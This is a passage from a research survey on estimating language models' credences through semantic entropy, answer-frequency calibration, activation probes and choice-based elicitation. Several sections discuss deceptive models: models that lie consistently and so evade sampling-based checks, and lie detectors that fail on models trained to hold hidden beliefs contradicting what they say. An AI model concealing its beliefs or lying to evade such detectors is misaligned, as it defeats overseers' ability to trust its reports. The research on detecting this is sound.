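The score is a poor guide to credence when an answer can reasonably leave the claim out. A sample biography that never mentions *Fight Club* does not support the sentence "He directed *Fight Club*". A model might affirm that sentence whenever asked but seldom include it in a biography, and the method would then treat it as doubtful. The version based on contradictions reduces this problem by ignoring the classifier's "neutral" label.

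### Semantic entropy

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which they designed for short answers to a specific question. The method samples several answers and groups those that entail each other, given the question. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy of the totals. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers and 0.33 if the first two count as one.

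When a model with 30 billion parameters answered each trivia question ten times, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the different meanings among the answers gave 0.79. The model averaged 3.89 different meanings on questions it got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. They also extended the method to biographies. A model asked to rewrite a sentence in a biography can choose which facts to include, and might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. So they split each biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer,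 and asked the original model those questions several times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

For models whose probabilities are not available, Farquhar and colleagues used a "discrete" variant, which replaces the probability of each group with its share of the sampled answers. It worked about as well as the standard version, and it is easier to interpret as a measure of credence because the shares are plain frequencies. The standard version adjusts the probabilities for answer length, after which the totals can exceed 1 and need rescaling.

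The grouping rule can also give the wrong credence. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Farquhar and colleagues' method put these answers in different groups because the year does not entail the date, and it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. All three answers support the proposition that the launch was in 1998. To estimate credence in a proposition, a researcher should count every answer that entails it, not only those that mean exactly the same thing.

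### Later tests of semantic entropy

Small samples can make a model look more certain than it is. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten trials. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a review of ways to measure models' uncertainty, cites evidence that both of the usual approximations underestimate semantic entropy, and it also cites a correction for the bias.

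Repeated sampling may also be unnecessary for detecting errors. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a score computed from the pattern of token entropies in a single answer. In that study, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample many answers. The score requires much less computation, but it does not show how a model divides its answers among Fincher, Coppola and Tarantino.

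Long answers create a more serious problem. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, although those that followed another were nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti attributes this to the first false claim becoming part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. For example, if the model has wrongly written that a man had a medical degree, the claim that he worked as a doctor fits well. Agreement among answers that share this text would then measure the model's confidence given the degree, not its confidence if asked afresh.

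### Temperature and truncation

Keeling and Street's main worry is that the researcher's settings can change how often each answer appears. If a model has credences, they argue, these should depend on its weights, and a user should not be able to alter them by changing the temperature. With two possible one-token answers, an answer whose probability is *p* at a temperature of 1 appears at temperature *T* with frequency

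$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

An answer with a probability of 0.70 appears about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 60% of the time at a temperature of 2. These figures may not hold when the model can word an answer in several ways, because temperature acts on tokens rather than meanings. For example, the model might begin the same 70% answer with any of seven tokens, each with a probability of 0.10, while the rival answer has one wording with a probability of 0.30.

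| Sampling setting | Share of the 70% answer, one wording | Share of the 70% answer, seven wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens allowed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Only the most probable token allowed | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature makes the answer more common if it has one wording, but less common if its probability is split among seven. With seven wordings, the model would even seem to favour the rival answer at a temperature of 0.5. Grouping the answers by meaning cannot correct this, because the temperature has already changed how often each one is sampled.

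Truncation, which removes improbable tokens before sampling, has a similar effect. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.92 would appear every time, and an alternative with a probability of 0.08 would never appear. Farquhar and colleagues used this threshold and a *k* of 50, so their samples could understate a model's uncertainty.

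Keeling and Street propose sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. They choose 1 because training typically uses that temperature, so the answers follow the probabilities the model learned. Kuhn and colleagues, however, found that semantic entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced the accuracy of the answers against their variety. The temperature that best predicts errors need not be the one that shows the model's credences without distortion.

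The proposal suits base models better than assistants. Post-training changes the weights, so an assistant's answers at temperature 1 also reflect what post-training rewarded. Using the right settings also doesn't answer Keeling and Street's objection to confidence reports, that no known mechanism makes a model's credences show up in its answers.

### Why answer frequencies might be calibrated

A person who wanted to give the right answer, and had a credence of 0.40 in Fincher and less in anyone else, would say "Fincher" every time. So would a model rewarded only for correct answers. The share of "Fincher" answers matches the credence only if something makes the speaker vary the answers in proportion to their confidence. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead interprets incompatible answers to the same question as a sign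 that the model has no stable belief, which is different from having a credence of 0.40.

Pretraining does favor varied answers, since it rewards matching the frequencies in the training text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a theory of how training on tokens could produce calibration at the level of meanings. They sample 50 answers to a question at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning, and take the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the most common answer should be right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

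Suppose a model is not calibrated, and its most common answer is right only 60% of the time when its share is 70%. The model could predict text better by making every wording of that answer slightly less probable whenever the share is 70%. Its average penalty for the choice between this answer and all others would fall from

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

to 0.673, the value when the share is 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. The proof holds for any way of grouping the answers, and they also prove a version for approximate calibration.

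The rest of the theory assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which has only partial theoretical support. Nakkiran and colleagues then ask when a model can easily learn to make an answer less probable. A model produces one token at a time, so it must adjust the probability of the first token before the rest of the answer exists. They prove that this adjustment takes little extra computation if the model already has access, at each point in the answer, to the probability that it will end up giving its most common answer. This shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

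This leads to the prediction that a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model doesn't need to be able to identify the right answer. The prediction applies only to questions that resemble the training data.

### Where the theory holds and where it fails

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Larger or more accurate models were no better calibrated than others.

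Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. This is consistent with the theory, which covers only training that rewards accurate prediction of text. A comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the type of post-training matters. The version fine-tuned on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but calibration was much worse in a version further trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

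Reasoning also made base models poorly calibrated, but in the opposite direction. On mathematics problems, their most common answer was right more often than its share of the attempts suggested. On one set of school problems, it was nearly always right but often had only a weak lead. Nakkiran and colleagues call this underconfidence, but it is underconfidence about the result of a vote among 50 attempts, not necessarily about a single attempt. If 45% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones, the vote gives the right answer, but a single attempt has only a 45% chance of being right.

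To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to base models and trained these weights to predict, without any reasoning, the answers the original model would reach. Models that predicted these answers well were also better calibrated, and the poorly calibrated cases were mostly those in which the model normally reasoned first. This is consistent with the theory, since a model often can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

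Farquhar and colleagues took the success of semantic entropy to suggest that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had shown. But semantic entropy compares several answers that the model never sees together, so the comparison might reveal something that no single run contains. The experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that, for short answers, a single run contains much of the same information, or at least that a little training can bring it out.

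This partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint by giving a plausible account of why a base model's answer frequencies should be informative, and the account has passed several tests. But it connects those frequencies to accuracy, whereas Keeling and Street asked for a connection to credences. The model has to predict its own future output, and predicting what it will say is different from being confident that it is true.

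The calibration is also limited to the most common answer. In Keeling and Street's example, it would justify reading Fincher's 40% share as a 40% chance of being right, but not reading Coppola's 35% or Tarantino's 25% the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that calibration for every answer at once is too much to expect in general, because a model would have to learn too many adjustments.

### Consistent false answers

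A model may give the same false answer every time because its training data contained a common misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions, because the true answers differ from what people often write. A model that has learned to match that text may repeat the error confidently. Post-training or a low temperature can also make a model repeat a false answer by suppressing the alternatives.

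Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that a different random draw could change them. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They say that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

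This limitation matters more for detecting errors than for measuring credence. A person who firmly believes a misconception also repeats it every time, and a good measure of credence should give that belief a high score. A model that has learned to lie is a harder case, because it can repeat a lie as consistently as an honest answer. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guard against this.

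### Calibrated frequencies without a credence

Calibrated answer frequencies are no better evidence of a credence than the calibrated reports of a model that imitates a doctor. A machine could answer each question by picking at random one of the documents that address it and reading out the answer. If answers that 70% of the documents agree on are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages, the machine's answers would be semantically calibrated at a temperature of 1. They would also be more consistent on questions where the documents agree. But the machine doesn't weigh the evidence on any question, and nothing in it corresponds to being 70% sure.

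The writers of those documents need not have been unsure either. If 40 of 100 named Fincher, 35 Coppola and 25 Tarantino, each might have been certain. The machine would reproduce their disagreement, and a researcher who took the 40% as a credence would attribute to the machine a doubt that none of the writers had. A base model is far more than a store of documents, but it too could answer "Fincher" 40% of the time because it represents the question as uncertain or because it imitates a mixture of confident people. A model of either kind would produce the same frequencies and pass the same calibration test.

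## Credence from internal activations

Answer frequencies alone cannot distinguish a model that is unsure from one that imitates a mixture of confident people. A model's activations might, so some researchers look for its confidence there, before it produces any text.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add a practical reason to look for credences in a model's activations. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the money and might not care about it. But anyone who runs an open model can see every activation, change any of them, and return the model to the same state before each test.

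### Building a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements that are clearly true or clearly false, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at one layer for the statement's last token. The last token is the natural choice because no earlier token's activations can reflect the whole statement. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the record for each statement is typically a list of 4,096 numbers, *φ*. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

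$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \phi + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *θ* and the constant *b*, but not the language model, until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. A weighted total of 0 gives a *p* of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. After training, the researcher can run "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" through the model and read *p* as the model's credence in that statement.

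Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected a model's activations to indicate whether a statement is true, because a model needs to track truth to predict text. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct a misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" may turn to the other planets. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, they took "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from a table of chemical elements and made a false counterpart by swapping in a value from another row. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can find more complicated patterns than a weighted sum. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

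For the model OPT-6.7b, the probe worked best on the 20th of 32 layers, where it classified 71% of statements correctly on average. Accuracy was 81% for statements about cities and companies but only 61% for those about animals. On the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token, average accuracy was 64%. When OPT was prompted with a few labelled examples and asked whether the statements were true, its accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. For a Llama 2 model, the probe reached an average of 83%.

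Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model might "know" that a statement it has just produced is false. This can happen because a model generates text one token at a time, without revising earlier ones. "Smallest" is a plausible next word after "Pluto is the", but "Pluto is the smallest" is hard to finish truthfully. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

### Predicting whether the model knows the answer

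Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) classifier on success rates instead of true and false statements. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, which teaches the classifier to output about 0.67. The classifier is an extra output, called a value head, that takes the activations at the end of the question as input, before the model begins to answer.

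The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how it did on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on all four tasks.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | Brier score, trivia training | AUROC, all four | Brier score, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
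| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

A classifier trained only on trivia questions ranked arithmetic questions well, but its scores were too inaccurate to use as probabilities. It gave low scores to almost every question that asked for the last word of a passage. If P(IK) measured a confidence that the model already had, the classifier should not need to relearn the scale for each subject.

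Kadavath and colleagues also trained the whole network along with the value head, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe of the original model. The training could have created some of the information that the value head uses. Even a perfect P(IK) can mislead, as in an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, where a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number at random will be right about three times in four, so P(IK) should be about 0.75, even though the model has shown no knowledge of which numbers are composite.

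### Contrast-consistent search

Both of these methods need labeled answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that doesn't, contrast-consistent search (CCS), because people may not be able to check the answers to the most important questions. CCS uses the fact that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so their probabilities should sum to 1. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a network other than truth to satisfy this rule.

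The method takes a large set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It records the activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. Finally, it trains a probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, choosing the weights that make this loss as small as possible on average:

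$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes pairs of probabilities that do not sum to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty that increases with the smaller probability in each pair. The method's final probability for "Yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻.

Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can find a direction that separates true from false but does not identify which end is true. Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment was more accurate, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same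 basic design as today's chatbots, the accuracy of CCS was 61.7%.

Prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions did not mislead most of the models, but they lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model did not fall (it was 82.1% before and 83.8% after), which is how a measure of belief should behave when a prompt changes only what a model says.

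Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a poor measure of *degrees* of belief. Suppose the probe gives a claim 0.6 and its negation 0.4. These sum to 1, so the consistency term of the loss is 0, but the confidence term is 0.16. Changing the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, whatever the model's credence. Training therefore pushes all the probe's outputs towards 0 or 1, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, conclude that CCS could at best reveal a model's full beliefs.

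### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that either method finds beliefs. They rebuilt both methods for Meta's LLaMA 30b. The supervised probes did well on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, which contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated versions of some of the scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

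| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The training data for the last column included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did little better than chance. Results for negated company statements were similar.

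A probe that ignored the word "not" and was right about 82% of the original facts would be right about only 18% of their negations. The probes scored above 18% but below the 50% expected from guessing, so they seem to have partly tracked whether the facts in a sentence belonged together and taken too little account of whether the sentence affirmed or denied them.

CCS failed more completely. On pairs made of a simple sentence and its negation, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, although its loss was very low. The probe had learned to detect "not". In the last layer, its output averaged 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for negated sentences. Every pair contains exactly one negated sentence, so detecting negation achieves as low a loss as detecting truth. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this but did not. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024)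 also points out that even when the subtraction does remove the grammatical difference, the most prominent remaining difference may not reflect knowledge.

### What else a probe could be tracking

More negated sentences in the training data would probably improve the supervised probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann think this would not solve a more basic problem. People can label only statements whose truth is settled, which excludes statements like "We are morally responsible for our choices". On settled statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked any of these instead of truth would pass the tests. If the labels contain popular mistakes, it might even score higher than a probe that tracked truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the statement that humans have five senses,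 which is commonly believed but not clearly true.

CCS needs no labels, so it can also use disputed statements. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that coherence cannot single out truth, because for any property, the probability that a claim is true and has the property, plus the probability that it doesn't meet both conditions, equals 1. Their argument doesn't quite work as stated, because CCS compares how strongly the same feature is present in a claim and in its negation. If a claim is true but hardly anyone believes it, neither the claim nor its negation is "true and commonly believed", so the two values would sum to 0, not 1. But common belief alone supports their conclusion. Wherever most people take one side, exactly one of a claim and its negation is commonly believed, so CCS cannot tell common belief from truth.

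Distinguishing a claim's truth from its popularity matters even more for measuring credence than for detecting errors. A base model is likely to represent what people commonly say, because that helps it predict text. A probe that recovered this representation would be reading something real inside the model, and its graded values would vary with the proposition. But for the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, those values would measure how popular the claim is, and a model could represent a claim as both very popular and false.

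LLaMA may still represent truth despite the failures, and Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether it does as an open empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein cite experiments in which the direction that separated true from false differed between affirmative and negative statements about cities. A probe trained on one kind of statement would fail on the other even if the model distinguished truth from falsehood in both. Results may also depend on model size. A comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that truth probes seemed to transfer better in larger Llama 2 models.

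A probe can also fail because it has the wrong form. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes attempts to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, from activations recorded while the models were still reasoning. Probes that used a weighted sum of one token's activations did about as well as chance, but those that combined activations from many tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, succeeded.

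### Why the probe's probability need not be the model's

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if a probe has found a representation of truth, its output might not be the model's credence. They imagine a person who forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. To be accurate, the forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but he believes the opposite and buys his own shares accordingly. Similarly, training penalizes a probe for inaccurate probabilities, so the probe learns to use the model's activations in whatever way reduces that penalty.

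The mathematics makes the point more exact. With enough data and a flexible enough form, a probe trained on true and false statements learns how often statements with given activations are true in the training data. The odds it gives are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\phi \mid \text{true})}{P(\phi \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

The "credence" a probe assigns depends partly on what share of its training statements are true. Suppose a certain pattern of activations is four times as common among true statements as among false ones. If half of the training statements are true, the probe assigns a statement with that pattern a 0.8 probability of being true. If only one in five is true, it assigns the same statement 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed.

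The formula also implies that if an overconfident model is nearly certain of a group of claims, but only 60% of them are true, a well-trained probe gives them about 0.6. Like Cara's rescaled forecasts, this figure no longer reflects the original confidence. Calibrating the probe on more labelled statements makes the figure follow the labels even more closely.

When a probe is trained on few statements, its probabilities depend on details of the fitting. A probe that takes a weighted sum of 4,096 activations can perfectly fit any labelling of 4,096 statements, even a random one, unless some of the activations are redundant. When a perfect fit exists, further training keeps pushing the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, so the confidence attributed to the model depends partly on when the researcher stops training the probe.

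A single straight direction may also fail to capture a graded quantity such as credence. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, another LessWrong post, reproduces an experiment in which Llama 3.2 1B reads a list of random integers and predicts the next. Its predictions show what it has inferred about the distribution the integers come from. As the researchers varied the distribution, the activations moved along a curve. A linear probe fitted at the two ends of such a curve could give wrong readings in the middle, where an uncertain credence would lie.

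### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They cite the failed probes described above as evidence that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. It is also easy to find features that would meet either of the other two criteria without being beliefs.

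| Criterion | What it requires | A feature that could pass it without being a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Being true and commonly believed |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, and survives rewording | Being commonly believed |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works on every subject | Containing the word "not" |
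| Use | The model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, to produce its output | Being plural, if one tests only whether changing the feature changes the output |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because they think beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do that. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, and only later works out which strange opinions the speaker holds. They would score the accuracy of credences with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. They also suggest testing on claims that no model could be in a position to know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A probe that gave this claim 0.97 would be measuring something other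 than a reasonable credence.

As well as treating a claim and its negation coherently, the method should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its coherence should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity, the requirement that a model track truth in the same way across subjects, is partly a convenience for researchers. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject could still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use statements about cities to find out what it believed about medicine.

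Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation, the condition missing from the uncle example, by changing its activations. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a prompt asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was apparently relying on that representation. The test is harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because a model trying to deceive would use the same belief differently from one trying to inform.

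A representation of what people commonly say might meet all four criteria. On settled questions it would be accurate and fairly coherent, it could work the same way across subjects, and a model trained to predict text would use it. To distinguish it from the model's own credence, researchers need questions that most people get wrong and evidence that the model doesn't share the mistake. The criteria also apply to full beliefs, so meeting them doesn't show that intermediate values represent degrees of confidence. If they do, changing a value from 0.9 to 0.6 should have a distinct effect, such as making the model hedge or check its answer.

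### Testing the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. Each of their probes took a weighted sum of activations, either from the main stream that runs through the layers or from a single attention head, which moves information between tokens. Large models separated true from false statements well, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support the view that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

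The uniformity result has two possible explanations. Training on varied data may help a probe ignore features that correlate with truth in only one subject and find a direction that the model uses across all subjects. Or the probe may find a compromise between several directions, each of which the model uses for a different subject. If steering along a direction learned from some subjects changes the model's behavior on others, that would support the first explanation. The moderate coherence is a bigger problem for measuring credence, because credence in a proposition should determine credence in its negation.

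*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measured coherence in more detail. It used calibrated probes on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and sorted statements about cities, medicines and word meanings into true, false and neither. It counted a model's credences in two statements, and in a conditional of the form "Given *x*, *P*", as coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution. No more than 0.21% of pairs in any test were exactly coherent. But the credences usually needed only small changes to become coherent, typically 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

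Part of that near-coherence may come from the training labels. Dies and colleagues labeled the conditionals using the same three-valued logic that they later used to test for coherence, so two probes that had learned their labels well would roughly agree even if the model had no coherent view. When they tried a simpler type of probe on the same models, the departures from coherence were larger.

Dies and colleagues treat the model as suspending belief about a statement if the probe puts it in the third class, "neither". For this class, they trained the probe on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The class needs careful interpretation because a model might be completely confident that a name is invented, which is different from being unsure where a real city is. They describe the probe's probabilities as estimates based on the model's representations,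 not as direct observations of a credence.

Evidence that a model uses the information a probe reads is stronger when the probe's reading predicts behavior that the truth of the proposition does not. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines when models retract wrong answers. Its probes indicated that models tended to "believe" the answers they stood by and disbelieve the ones they retracted, even when this did not match the facts. Steering a model towards belief in its answer suppressed retractions, and steering it towards disbelief strongly promoted them. Steering towards disbelief also made the model more likely to generate further information about the answer, such as a person's birthplace, as if to check it. A credence should influence behavior in these ways, and because the readings could differ from the facts, the probe was not simply detecting truth.

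### Personas and hidden beliefs

A model's beliefs should also stay the same when it plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tried eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models that had adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. This may be because the activations represent what is true according to the persona. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the directions other researchers had described as a model's beliefs are sensitive to context, including preceding sentences on a related subject.

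A model's credence in a claim about who directed a film should change if an earlier sentence provides evidence about the director, but not if the earlier sentence is an instruction to pretend. A probe whose output changes in both cases may be measuring how well a statement fits the text so far.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that judged the tested model's reasoning. On 31 open models prompted to lie, all four tended to work better the more capable the model was. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs by reading the models' chains of reasoning. The probes and the probability classifier did much worse on these models. The judge still scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, but it had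 an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is weak evidence of a lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined why probes are often more accurate than models' answers, which some researchers had taken as a sign of deception. Much of the disagreement arose where the probe or the model was uncertain. For example, a probe probability of 0.55 and an output probability of 0.45 fall on opposite sides of 0.5 but represent almost the same degree of confidence in a claim.

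### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its designer trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a tool that describes activations in words. The method trains two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the method needs no labels for truth or belief.

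Such a description might reveal that a model was unsure about Fincher, or that it was playing a character who was sure. But the training rewards a description for helping to rebuild an activation, which does not tie "fairly sure" to any particular probability. To get a credence from the phrase, a researcher would have to convert it to a number, as Tian and colleagues did with the phrases in ChatGPT's reports. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the tool, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and that they vary with the layer. It also notes that editing a description and feeding the result back into the model changed the model's output in some examples. A researcher could test degrees of confidence in the same way, by changing "certain" to "fairly sure" in a description and checking whether the model became more likely to change its answer.

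## Testing credences against choices, probability rules and new evidence

Researchers can test an estimate of a model's confidence by checking what it implies, whichever technique produced it. A model that really is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* should accept some bets on the claim and refuse others. It should also be about 25% confident that he didn't direct it, and become less confident that he did after reading credits that name someone else.

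### Inferring credences from choices

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by how the person would act on them. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, but could cross the fields to ask someone for directions. The further the traveller would walk to ask, the less sure of the road the traveller must be. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the approach a full set of axioms. A person whose preferences among uncertain prospects obey these axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Those preferences also determine a single set of credences. Choices can be evidence of a credence whether or not credences are just patterns of choices.

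Suppose a quiz gives one point for a right answer, takes away two for a wrong one and gives nothing for a pass. If *p* is a player's credence in their best answer, the expected score from answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-2) = 3p - 2$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p* is above 2/3, so a player who answers shows a credence of at least 2/3, and one who passes shows a credence of at most 2/3. Varying the penalty narrows the range, because the threshold for a penalty of *L* points is *L*/(*L* + 1). A player who answers when the penalty is two points but passes when it is three has a credence between 2/3 and 3/4.

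The inference assumes that the player is trying only to maximize expected points. Suppose post-training has made a model reluctant to leave a question unanswered, so that it treats passing as equivalent to losing half a point. It will then answer whenever 3*p* − 2 is above −0.5, or whenever *p* is above 0.5. A model that answers could therefore have a credence of 0.7 and no such reluctance, or a credence of 0.55 and this reluctance. Savage's method recovers both values and credences from a large set of choices, but only if those choices are consistent. Researchers can tell a language model what each outcome is worth, but they can't be sure that it will choose according to those values.

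### Tests that assume no particular goal

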